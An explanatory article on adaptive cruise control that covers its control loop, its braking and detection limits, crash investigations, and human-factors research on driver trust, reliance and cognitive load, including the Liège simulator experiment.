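# Over-trust in partial automation: adaptive cruise control, cognitive load and the lessons for AI assistants

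## What adaptive cruise control does and what it leaves to the driver

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a system that holds a speed the driver sets and slows the car when necessary to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. The driver steers and remains responsible for everything the car does. Carmakers first sold ACC in Japan in 1995, and most models on the market now offer it, according to a review by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*.

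Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a form of partial automation, in which a machine does part of a task while a person remains responsible for all of it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have observed drivers using it since the 1990s. Much of their work concerns over-trust, which means expecting a system to do more than it can in a given situation. People now hand parts of their work to AI assistants on similar terms, so this research has become relevant beyond driving. How much of it applies to AI assistants depends on exactly what ACC does and what it leaves to the driver.

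### The control loop

To use ACC, a driver sets a speed, say 110 km/h, and picks a following gap from a few options. A controller then adjusts the throttle and brakes many times a second. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the international standard for ACC, lists three inputs to the controller: the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's own motion and the driver's commands. The controller also sends some status information to the driver.

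On an empty road, adaptive cruise control works like ordinary cruise control. When its sensor (a radar or a laser, in some cars combined with a camera) detects a slower vehicle in the lane, the controller switches from holding a set speed to holding a gap. The gap is the time the car would take, at its present speed, to reach the spot where the vehicle ahead is now. Engineers settled on a time gap in the mid-1990s, when studies showed that a controller keeping a fixed distance could not be made stable. Human drivers also keep a fairly constant time gap, usually between 1 and 2 seconds. Korbmacher and colleagues give the range in the ISO standard as 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

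One of the simplest models in their review fits on a line:

acceleration = (g/T − v) / τ

Here g is the gap in metres, T is the chosen time gap, v is the car's speed, and τ is a time constant for how quickly the controller corrects an error. The term g/T is the speed at which the car would cover the current gap in T seconds. If the car is going faster than that, the result is negative and the car brakes. In the model, if T is less than twice τ in a line of such cars, a small slowdown at the front grows as it travels back, so a slower controller needs a longer time gap.

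Commercial controllers are more elaborate, and manufacturers do not publish them, so researchers have to work out their behaviour from test drives. On a Swedish test track, five cars from four manufacturers took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to respond to the car in front. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute these slow responses to manufacturers' preference for a comfortable ride. In an American test with eight ACC cars in a row, a disturbance of 6 mph grew to 19 mph by the end of the line, and the last car fell below the minimum speed at which its ACC would operate.

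Manufacturers also limit how hard ACC can brake. For *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements*, Moeckli, Brown and colleagues (2015) built a simulated system modelled on Toyota's and checked it against a 2010 Toyota Avalon. The simulated system could brake at up to 0.3 g, roughly a third of what a car can manage on a dry road. When harder braking was needed, an alert sounded and the driver had to act. The system offered following gaps of 1.24, 2.04 and 3.04 seconds, and its sensor covered 400 feet (122 metres) ahead in a cone 16 degrees wide.

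### A car cuts in

At 110 km/h a car travels 30.6 metres per second, so the middle setting of 2.04 seconds leaves a gap of 62 metres. Suppose another car pulls into that gap, 30 metres ahead, doing 80 km/h. The distance between the cars shrinks by 8.3 metres per second, and if nobody brakes they collide in 3.6 seconds.

With τ at one second, the formula above gives a deceleration of 1.6 g, which is more than the tyres can deliver and five times the cap, so the system brakes at 0.3 g. If it brakes immediately, the car sheds its excess speed in 2.8 seconds, closes 12 metres of the gap and ends up 18 metres behind the car ahead. If the system takes 1.7 seconds to respond, which was the quickest response on the Swedish track, the final gap is 4 metres. If it takes 2.5 seconds, the cars collide.

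This calculation combines a braking cap and delays taken from different cars. The delays come from steady following and may differ when a car cuts in, and many cars also have a separate emergency braking system. Still, the margin is thin, and small changes affect it a lot. If the car cutting in had been doing 90 km/h instead of 80, even the slowest response would have left about 11 metres. The driver has to tell these two cases apart by eye in a second or two.

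When the car ahead leaves the lane, ACC accelerates back to the set speed. It can also accelerate when the sensor loses a vehicle that is still ahead, which Moeckli and colleagues describe as common on tight curves. For example, if a driver follows a lorry off the motorway at 70 km/h with the speed still set to 110, the lorry can leave the sensor's field of view as it rounds the bend of the exit ramp, and the car then speeds up into the curve. Drivers in the study, all ACC owners, often complained about abrupt acceleration in their own cars, and some suggested limiting it in bends.

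### Vehicles that are standing still

Many ACC systems respond poorly, or not at all, to a vehicle that was already stationary when the sensor first detected it. The standard permits this, since ACC is "not required to react to stationary or slow moving objects", according to ISO's summary (2018). A full-speed-range system will, however, try to stop behind a vehicle it has been tracking.

Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it cannot easily distinguish a stopped car from a fixed structure. Signs, overpasses and bridge abutments also return echoes, and from a moving car they all approach at the same speed as a stopped car. A controller that braked for every such echo would brake hard needlessly on open motorway, with traffic close behind.

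Ford's adaptive cruise control (ACC) is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving if the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The owner's manual does not mention this. The NTSB investigated two crashes from 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars travelling at over 70 mph struck stationary vehicles at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and three people died. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives a slightly lower threshold of 62 mph. It also reports a pattern of complaints from owners who had expected ACC to slow for a stopped or slow car and had to brake hard themselves.

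Better detection would solve only part of the problem. From 110 km/h, a car braking at 0.3 g needs 159 metres to stop, but the sensor in the Toyota-based system has a range of only 122 metres. Even if the system recognised a stopped car at that distance and braked immediately, it would hit that car at about 53 km/h.

The study by Moeckli and colleagues included 24 owners who used ACC in their own cars at least once a month. Only two understood that it did not detect stopped vehicles, and eighteen thought it would slow or stop the car for one.

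### Levels of automation

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, which the engineering standards body SAE International defines in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Only the lower levels matter for ACC.

| Level | Who steers | Who brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
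| 1: driver assistance, with ACC alone | Driver | System | Driver |
| 2: partial driving automation, usually ACC plus lane centering | System | System | Driver |
| 3: conditional driving automation | System | System | System, with a person ready to take over on request |

The last column does not change between Level 0 and Level 2. A Level 2 car can steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without help, but the driver is still responsible for noticing everything it misses. The levels describe the role a design assigns to each party, regardless of what the people in the car actually do. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road with ACC on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

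Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it steps in only briefly and does not perform any of the driving continuously. Drivers can easily confuse it with ACC, since both brake for the car ahead. *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors* (Aldugom, Izen and colleagues, 2025) notes that manufacturers offer ACC as a convenience and generally do not design it to brake fully in an emergency.

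### Engage, monitor, disengage

A driver with ACC makes three decisions. The driver first decides whether to engage it, given the road and weather, and what speed and gap to set. While it runs, the driver decides how closely to monitor the system and the road. Finally, the driver decides when to disengage it, typically by pressing the brake or a button.

These three decisions should be considered separately, because evidence about one is little guide to the others. One driver may switch ACC on at every opportunity and never look away from the traffic, while another may use it only twice a month but spend both trips on the phone. Trust, a belief about how well the system will perform, may influence all three decisions. Researchers distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is what the driver then does.

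The driver also has the least control over the decision to disengage. Sometimes an alert forces it. Sometimes the system disengages by itself, as it did in the last car in the American test, and a driver who doesn't notice wrongly believes that the system still controls the speed (mode confusion). Sometimes the driver gets no alert because the system has not detected a stopped car.

The dashboard typically shows the driver whether ACC is on, the set speed, the chosen gap, and an icon when the sensor has found a vehicle to follow. The driver can also feel the car slow down, and in a 2016 study that Aldugom and colleagues review, drivers treated that deceleration as a cue to look ahead. The car does not show how uncertain the sensor readings are, whether the controller has classed an object as stationary and is ignoring it, or how much harder ACC is allowed to brake.

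Hours of smooth following in ordinary traffic may also teach a driver very little about how ACC copes with a sudden slowdown. *openACC* (2020), a database of road and track tests that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre maintains, includes recordings of the same cars with ACC on and off. In steady traffic, ACC accelerated more gently than the human drivers did. When the leading car changed speed, the ACC cars responded late and then braked harder than the humans, sometimes uncomfortably. This is partly because these systems follow one vehicle ahead, or in some cases two, while an attentive person can see brake lights much further up the road.

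### Cognitive load

Each of these decisions takes some thought, and the driver may be thinking about something else. Cognitive load is the demand on working memory and attention when a task requires someone to plan, decide, catch errors, keep things in mind or suppress a habit. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, distinguish the distraction this load causes from visual distraction, which takes the eyes off the road, and manual distraction, which takes a hand off the wheel. A driver brooding over an argument can be cognitively distracted with both eyes on the road and both hands on the wheel. Typing an address into a navigation screen involves all three kinds of distraction at once, so it is a poor task for studying any one of them.

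To study mental load without occupying the driver's eyes or hands, experimenters use tasks that drivers hear and answer aloud. One is mental arithmetic, such as counting backwards in sevens. Another is the n-back task, in which the driver hears a string of digits and repeats each one after a delay. In the easiest version (0-back), the driver repeats the digit just heard. In the 2-back version, the driver says the digit from two places earlier, so the correct responses to 3, 9, 7, 4 are silence, silence, 3, 9. The experimenter can raise the load in steps by lengthening the delay.

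Measuring the result is harder because cognitive load has no unit, so researchers can only compare one condition with another. In the detection response task, the driver feels a vibration, hears a tone or sees a small light every 3 to 5 seconds and responds by pressing a button strapped to a finger. Slower presses and more misses than in a drive without the extra task indicate a higher load. A driver checking a mirror can miss a dashboard light even when load is low, and a vibration on the collarbone avoids this problem.

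After a task, people use NASA-TLX, a questionnaire developed for aircraft crews, to rate six things: mental, physical and time demand, performance, effort and frustration. It is cheap and easy to run. But people fill it in from memory, the last few minutes may affect the whole rating, and the combined score doesn't separate mental effort from visual and manual effort. Measuring pupil size doesn't require answers from the driver, and pupils widen as mental demand rises. They also react to light, including brake lights and traffic signals, so this method works much better in a simulator than on the road.

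The detection response task can itself affect driving in a way that matters for research on ACC. In an experiment by Stojmenova and Sodnik, drivers had to hold 130 km/h on a simulated motorway. Answering the task's signals made their acceleration less steady, though it did not change their average speed or pupil size. Because ACC takes over the job of keeping a steady speed, the task could give drivers in an ACC study a reason to switch it on.

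## When trust in a system is too high

Most owners in the study by Moeckli and colleagues mistakenly believed that ACC would brake for a stationary vehicle. That belief could be dangerous, but it is little evidence of how those owners drive, since some may brake early for every queue out of habit. Researchers studying over-trust have to distinguish what people believe about a machine from what they do with it.

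### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Earlier authors had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk and even the risky act itself. Lee and See separate these meanings with a sequence from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, such as switching the system on or leaving it on. A driver may trust ACC and intend to use it, yet never find a quiet moment in heavy traffic to set it up.

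Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Because over-trust depends on both the person and the system, measuring the person alone cannot detect it. A driver's complete confidence that ACC will follow a moving lorry on a dry, straight motorway may be well calibrated. If the lorry then changes lanes and reveals a stationary queue ahead, the same confidence in ACC is over-trust.

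Lee and See also distinguish two ways trust can be specific. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity may trust ACC to keep a gap but not to handle stopped cars. Trust with high temporal specificity changes when conditions do, for example when heavy rain begins. A driver whose trust has neither may trust ACC the right amount on average, but too little on the open road and too much near the end of a queue.

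In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced four terms for what people do with automation. Use is voluntarily switching it on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, often because of too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who work with the machine. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

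Misuse often follows from over-trust, but each can occur alone, as a few invented drivers show:

- A tired driver distrusts ACC but switches it on for the trip home, because holding a steady speed has become hard work. The driver keeps a foot over the brake. This is reliance without trust.
- Another driver is sure that ACC stops for anything, but enjoys driving and never turns it on. This is over-trust without reliance.
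- A third knows exactly which vehicles ACC ignores and reads messages anyway, betting on a clear road. This is misuse with well-calibrated trust, and a better manual would not cure it.
- A haulage firm orders its drivers to keep ACC on in all weather. The firm is abusing automation even if every driver watches the road closely.

A study by Dickie and Boyle (2009), which Aldugom and colleagues review, similarly found that real drivers reported high trust in ACC whether they knew its limits, did not know them or were unsure. Trust ratings alone would not have distinguished these groups, but the unaware and unsure drivers were more likely to use ACC on curvy roads or when tired.

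### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

Whether someone hands over a task also depends on how well they think they could do it themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this in the early 1990s with a simulated plant for pasteurising juice. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes how operators controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual. The experimenters introduced faults and asked operators to rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own ability to control the plant by hand.

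*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments. In the first, trust changed gradually, and a fault's effect spread over several trials. In the second, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work between themselves and the machine. A statistical model combining the two with each operator's bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of automatic control. The third experiment, with different faults, gave the same result. In the fourth, operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted.

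Operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Their trust was also fairly specific to each controller. A fault in one did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

Trust and self-confidence explain only part of the high percentages, though. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) report that operators' use of automatic control also depended on how much they had already been using it. Some of the model's success therefore comes from habit and personal bias.

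Gao and Lee turned the comparison into a formula:

preference for automatic control = trust − self-confidence

In Gao and Lee's model, the operator switches to automatic control when this preference rises above a threshold, and back to manual when it falls below the negative of that threshold. They set the threshold at 0.27. At each step, trust moves only part of the way towards the latest evidence, and they set that fraction at one half.

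Suppose an operator's trust is 1.0 and their self-confidence stays at 0.8. A fault then cuts the automation's apparent capability to 0.2. Leaving out the model's random variation, trust falls to 0.6 and then to 0.4. The operator's preference for automation, which is trust minus self-confidence, is −0.2 after the first step, so they stay with automatic control. It is −0.4 after the second, and they take over. If the automation is then completely repaired, trust climbs back towards 1.0, but the preference can never exceed 0.2. That is too low for the operator to switch back, even once they trust the automation more than themselves.

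The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in data from 24 operators of a similar simulated plant. But Gao and Lee chose some of its settings to fit those same data, so this is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

People can also be too confident in themselves. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), very few operators switched to automatic control when a disturbance spoiled manual control, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible, but the two situations are not quite equivalent because they then had no real alternative. The first result still shows that people can overrate their own control relative to the machine's.

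There is some evidence that drivers make the same comparison. Lee and See review a study of a navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

### When it is reasonable to engage

Lee and Moray's work describes how people choose. Whether they choose well is a separate question, and a comparison of expected costs gives a simple answer. Engaging ACC is reasonable when the expected loss from failures the driver misses, plus the effort of supervising, is lower than the expected loss and effort of driving manually:

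f × m × L + S < h × L + W

On the left, f is the number of situations per trip that ACC cannot handle, m is the share of those situations that the driver misses, L is the loss from a collision and S is the effort of supervising. On the right, h is the number of collisions per trip if the driver controls speed and distance manually, and W is the effort of doing so. Collisions unrelated to speed or distance are equally likely with or without ACC, so they cancel out.

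In this invented example, ACC fails on one trip in 100, and the driver misses one failure in 1,000. Each missed failure causes a collision that costs €50,000. Driving manually, the driver would have one such collision in 100,000 trips. The driver would pay €1 per trip to avoid the effort of supervising ACC and €3 to avoid the effort of driving manually. Manual driving therefore costs €3.50 per trip, made up of €0.50 in expected collisions and €3 in effort. ACC costs €1.50, made up of €0.50 in expected collisions and €1 in effort, so the driver should switch it on.

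| True situation | Failures per trip | Share missed | Expected loss | Total with ACC | Total without ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the driver believes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | €0.50 | €1.50 | €3.50 |
| ACC fails more often | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | €5 | €6 | €3.50 |
| Driver misses more failures | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | €5 | €6 | €3.50 |
| Both | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | €50 | €51 | €3.50 |

In the second row, the driver underestimates how often ACC fails. Perhaps there is a queue beyond a bend on the route every evening, and ACC handles queues badly. In the third row, the driver judges ACC's failure rate correctly but overestimates their own chance of catching its failures. Either mistake alone makes engaging ACC the worse choice. Making both is far worse than making either one, because the rate of failures is multiplied by the rate at which the driver misses them.

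Experience would correct the second mistake very slowly. The driver in the third row catches 99 failures out of 100 and misses one about every 10,000 trips, or once in almost 14 years at two trips a day. Until then, every failure the driver notices seems to confirm that their supervision works.

The rule also shows why comparing trust with self-confidence can mislead. Even if a driver is right that ACC keeps a gap better than they do, the decision also depends on m, and noticing that a machine has silently failed is a different skill from driving. Watching more closely lowers m but raises S. If supervising becomes as tiring as driving, only greater safety can justify using the system.

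Gao and Lee start from a simpler comparison of this kind, in which automatic control gains 500 points if a fault would have spoiled manual control and loses 500 if the automation itself fails. Manual control gains 200 if the automation would have failed and loses 200 if a fault spoils manual control. If exactly one of these faults will occur, automatic control is the better choice when the operator gives an automation fault a weight below one half. In their model, this weight reflects how much attention the operator gives to each possibility, and it fluctuates. Someone who dwells on a recent failure may therefore switch the automation off even though its failure rate hasn't changed.

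Whether a driver was right to engage ACC depends on whether their estimates were reasonable, not on whether the trip ended in a collision. In the first row of the table, the driver will still have a collision once in 100,000 trips, the same rate as when driving manually. Drivers' estimates depend on how they learn about the system.

### How drivers form their beliefs about ACC

Many drivers first learn about ACC from a description, perhaps from a manual or a salesperson. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tested how much that description matters. They selected 51 participants from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups. One group read a realistic description that covered all the potential failures, the second read an idealised description that mentioned none, and the third read an incorrect one.

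Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that with experience, even drivers who started with incomplete or incorrect ideas moved towards a realistic understanding of the system. Not telling drivers about the system's problems raised their trust and acceptance at first, but both declined steadily as they ran into its limits. The more drivers had to revise their understanding, the less they trusted and accepted ACC. The thesis concludes that learning by trial and error, without accompanying information, is not enough for stable trust.

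This seems hard to reconcile with the owners who used ACC every month and still expected it to stop for a stationary car. Aldugom and colleagues cite a more extreme figure from Llaneras (2007), who found that 99% of ACC users did not know about this limit. The likely explanation is that experience corrects drivers' beliefs only about the limits they encounter. A driver soon notices that ACC accelerates abruptly. But a stopped car on a clear motorway is rare, and a driver who sees one in time will probably brake before finding out whether ACC would.

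In a 2021 study by DeGuzman and Donmez, which Aldugom and colleagues also review, even owners tended to overestimate what their systems could do, and they did not necessarily know more than non-owners. Non-owners who knew more about ACC's limits trusted it less. Two other studies in the review found that trust in ACC rose with experience, even when that experience included failures. This differs from the steady decline Beggiato found, possibly because the drivers had different expectations or met different failures. Lee and See report, for instance, that a small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large but constant one.

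First impressions can also reinforce themselves. A person can judge how well ACC controls a car only while it is on. Lee and See point out that a small difference in initial trust may lead one person to use an automated system and another to keep manual control. The first person then sees it work and trusts it more, while the second learns nothing that could change their mind.

### Trust and late braking

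So far, most of the evidence has been about the decision to engage. In *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019) studied the decision to disengage and whether the position of a driver's foot reveals how much they trust ACC.

Thirteen people drove a simulator with ACC set to 100 km/h, but equipment problems left usable data from only ten. Drivers reported their trust continuously with two paddles on the steering wheel. Touching neither paddle meant complete trust, holding one meant moderate trust, and holding both meant complete distrust. A camera tracked the right leg and foot. In the first of three drives, each about 20 minutes long, ACC handled smooth lane changes and cars cutting in. The second drive had sharper manoeuvres, which ACC still handled safely. At the end of the third, a large trailer ahead swerved around a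 stopped vehicle, and the driver had to intervene.

Five of the ten drivers hit the stopped vehicle, and one of them never braked. Among the nine who did brake, those who reported more trust during the event braked later (correlation 0.75). One driver with high trust avoided a collision only by braking very hard, and stopped less than half a metre from the vehicle.

The result for foot position was weaker. Eight of the drivers reported complete trust more than 84% of the time. They mostly kept their feet on the pedals whatever level of trust they reported, although their feet were sometimes far away when they trusted ACC completely. The other two, who were cautious and reported complete trust less than 10% of the time, showed the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that these two made up for being less ready mentally by being more ready physically, but with two people this is little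 more than a guess. A foot far from the pedals may be a warning sign in some drivers, but a driver with a foot on the brake may still trust the system.

The link between trust and late braking is also hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues measured trust during the emergency. A driver who was slow to notice the danger would have been late both to squeeze the paddles and to brake, so the correlation could reflect attention as much as trust. Not touching the paddles also counted as complete trust, so a driver who forgot about them would have looked very trusting. A trust rating from just before the trailer swerved would have been a better test.

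Another experiment found no link between drivers' trust in ACC and their reaction when it failed. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared regular users with people who had never used the system. Drivers' understanding of ACC did influence their reaction. The study had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect of trust.

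### Do trust questionnaires predict behaviour?

If what people say about their trust doesn't predict what they do, as findings like this one suggest, over-trust may be a poor explanation for accidents.

A recent US Army study supports the objection. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators handle four simulated flight tasks at once, any of which they could hand over to automation. The aviators completed a questionnaire beforehand about their general tendency to trust automation, and another after each of four trials about the system they had just used. Neither score predicted how long they kept the automation on. They were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management than communications or system monitoring. Workload also mattered when the software prompted them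 to use automation.

In one condition of a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught only 18.7%.

The Army study had only seventeen participants, too few to reveal a moderate relationship reliably, and each trial lasted only about five minutes. The aviators may not have had time to learn how reliable the automation was, since they used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Other research has found trust ratings and behaviour changing together, as they did in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), a simulator study with 30 drivers that tested spoken messages about stopped vehicles ahead. The messages increased trust, but they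 also gave drivers a good reason to look away from the road, so higher trust may not have caused the change in behaviour.

The objection is strongest when researchers use a single, general trust score to compare people. Lee's ratings from the pasteurisation plant worked better, probably because he collected them repeatedly, tracked changes within each person and took self-confidence into account. In Lee and See's account, reliance depends on workload, the effort of engaging the system and perceived risk as well as trust.

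Over-trust also depends on what the system can do, which a general question about trust leaves out. In two studies by Gaspar and colleagues, which Aldugom and colleagues review, drivers who understood ACC better responded faster in situations at the edge of its abilities, such as when it did not detect a slow motorcycle. In a 2024 study from the same review, training improved drivers' understanding of ACC, but their understanding afterwards was unrelated to their trust in it. Asking drivers whether their car will brake for a stopped lorry therefore seems more useful for finding over-trust than asking how much they trust it.

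## Does cognitive load make drivers switch on cruise control?

Mentally busy drivers have a reason to switch on ACC, whatever they think of it, because it gives them one less task to do. If they regularly do so, they use the system most when they are least able to supervise it. That would be a problem even for drivers whose trust is well calibrated.

Few researchers have tested whether cognitive load makes drivers switch on adaptive cruise control (ACC). Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) point out in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* that most studies examine how automation affects the driver's state, rather than how that state affects the use of automation. Their experiment at the University of Liège in Belgium found no effect of cognitive load on the use of ACC.

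### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that drivers under cognitive load will use adaptive cruise control more. Keeping a steady speed and a steady gap to the car ahead takes effort, and a driver who is also following a difficult conversation has less effort to spare.

Cognitive load could instead make drivers less likely to switch on ACC, because setting it up and supervising it also take effort. A driver doing mental arithmetic may find it easier to keep using the pedals, which experienced drivers do almost without thinking.

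Cognitive load can make ACC either more or less worthwhile in the cost comparison from the previous section. In that invented example, ACC cost the driver €1.50 per trip and manual driving cost €3.50. Suppose load doubles the effort of both driving and supervising. Manual driving then costs €6.50 and ACC €2.50, so the advantage of ACC grows from €2 to €4. But load may also make the driver miss more of ACC's failures. If the share missed rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, ACC costs €7 and manual driving is the better choice. A driver who doesn't notice that they are supervising less well will still switch ACC on.

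The first prediction also assumes that automation reduces mental effort, and the evidence is mixed. Halin and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Stanton and Young as evidence that it does. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi, which found no significant difference in mental workload between manual driving and Level 2 automation. Vasta and Biondi argue that the reduction may appear only in experienced users or on long drives.

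### Six drives, with and without mental arithmetic

In the Liège experiment, 29 people (22 men and 7 women, average age 32) drove the same simulated route six times. Each drive lasted about eight minutes. It started in a small town with pedestrians and traffic lights, continued on a three-lane highway and returned to the start. Thirteen of the drivers had driven a car with ACC before, and all of them practised with the simulated system first. They could then switch it on and off whenever they liked.

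The route had 37 vehicles in the simplest version and 80 in the middle one. The most complex version also had 80 vehicles, plus three roadworks zones that closed one or two lanes. Everyone drove each version twice, once with a secondary task and once without. In the task, a voice read out two-digit numbers to add, such as 83 + 42, and the driver answered aloud. The order of the drives varied from person to person.

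| Traffic | Activations, no sums | Activations, with sums | Time engaged, no sums | Time engaged, with sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 vehicles | 3.4 | 3.1 | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| 80 vehicles | 3.2 | 3.3 | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| 80 vehicles and roadworks | 4.0 | 3.7 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

Time engaged is the share of the car's moving time during which cruise control was on. Averaged over the three versions, it was 48.4% without the sums and 48.3% with them (p = .947). The sums had no significant effect on the number of activations either (p = .506).

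Traffic did affect how long drivers kept ACC on. They had it engaged for 52.5% of the drive in the simplest version and 42.5% in the most complex, which included roadworks (p = .022). The number of activations did not change significantly. Activations reflect the decision to engage ACC, whereas time engaged also depends on when the driver disengages it.

More than doubling the number of vehicles lowered the share of time drivers used ACC by only 2.5 percentage points. Adding roadworks lowered it by another 7.5 points, although this second drop was not statistically significant by itself. The speed limit fell from 90 km/h to 70 in the roadworks, and the simulated ACC did not adjust to speed limits. A driver who wanted to keep using it had to change the set speed in steps of 5 km/h, with four presses on the way in and four on the way out. Drivers may therefore have used ACC less there both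 because it was a nuisance to adjust and because they doubted it could cope.

### What the drivers said

After each drive, the participants explained why they had or had not used ACC. They mostly mentioned the traffic, the highway and ACC's help in keeping to the speed limit. They said they switched it off when traffic required it and at highway exits, where they needed to brake.

The drivers' comments on load support both predictions. They reported using ACC during demanding tasks to help them manage everything at once, but they also said it was hard to activate in complex traffic, especially while they were doing sums.

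The paper does not report how many drivers gave each answer. If load led some to use ACC more and others to use it less, they could cancel out in the average, but drivers should then differ more from one another when they are doing sums. They did in the version with roadworks, where the standard deviation of time with ACC engaged rose from 19.2 to 24.1 percentage points. In the other two versions it fell, from 18.2 to 15.4 and from 21.9 to 15.0. A split is therefore possible in the hardest traffic but unlikely as a general explanation.

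The drivers who said ACC helped them cope might also have used it anyway. Someone who usually drives with ACC on a clear highway will have it on during the sums and can sincerely say that it helped.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The p-value of .947 means that if load had no effect, 94.7% of such experiments would still show a difference at least as large as this one by chance. It is not the probability that load has no effect. A small sample can produce a high p-value even when the effect is real.

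With 29 drivers, each compared with themselves, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 0.54 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the shift varies between drivers. If that standard deviation was 10 percentage points, the experiment could reliably detect a change of 5.4 points in the time cruise control was engaged, or about 26 seconds of an eight-minute drive. If it was 15 points, the detectable change rises to 8.1 points, or 39 seconds. Detecting changes half as large would have required about four times as many drivers.

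Under the same two assumptions, the margin of error for the observed difference is ±3.8 or ±5.7 points. The result is good evidence against a large effect under these conditions, such as drivers under cognitive load using ACC 50% more. A difference of two or three points is still quite possible.

The timing of the load also limits the result. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same 29 drivers, explains that the load came in short bursts. Each sum took about seven seconds from the start of the question to the answer, and then the driver had a break. The n-back task, which many other studies use, keeps the load up continuously. In Liège a driver could finish a sum before deciding about ACC, and averaging over the whole drive would hide any effect that lasted only a few seconds. Comparing the seconds during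 and just after each sum with the quiet periods would be a more sensitive test.

Drivers noticed the extra load from the sums but did not change how much they used ACC. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of how complicated it was to drive safely rose from 2.6 to 3.4 in the simplest traffic and from 3.4 to 4.9 in the most complex.

The drives were also short, which gave drivers little time to benefit from the effort of setting up ACC. They left limited room for ACC use to increase, too. The highway took up about five of the eight minutes, so a driver who used ACC for the whole highway and never in town would have had it on for a little over 60% of the drive, or somewhat more if stops at traffic lights are excluded. In the simplest traffic, average use was already above 50%.

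Pressing the brake pedal in the simulator also neither switched ACC off nor slowed the car, so drivers had to switch it off with a button on the steering wheel. In an ordinary car, braking is the quickest way to switch ACC off. Drivers who knew the brake would not work may have been reluctant to turn ACC on, particularly while distracted, which would have hidden a tendency to delegate more. But distracted drivers may also have left ACC on longer because switching it off took more thought. The experiment cannot separate these effects, and the time drivers spent with ACC on is a poor guide to when people would switch off a real system.

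### Speed and lane keeping

Halin and colleagues also measured how well people drove with ACC on and off. With a tolerance of 5%, which allows 94.5 km/h in a 90 zone, drivers kept to the speed limit for 96% to 98% of the time when driving manually, depending on the version of the drive, and for 98% to almost 100% with ACC. Without the tolerance, the figures were 92% to 95% for manual driving and 39% to 77% with ACC. Most of this difference came from very small excesses. The simulated controller sometimes overshot its set speed slightly, and some drivers may have set it slightly too high.

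The drivers also kept a steadier position in the lane with ACC on. In the simplest traffic, with no sums to do, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position, the usual measure of steadiness, was 0.67 metres in manual driving and 0.51 metres with ACC. The benefit was smaller and not statistically significant in the version with roadworks.

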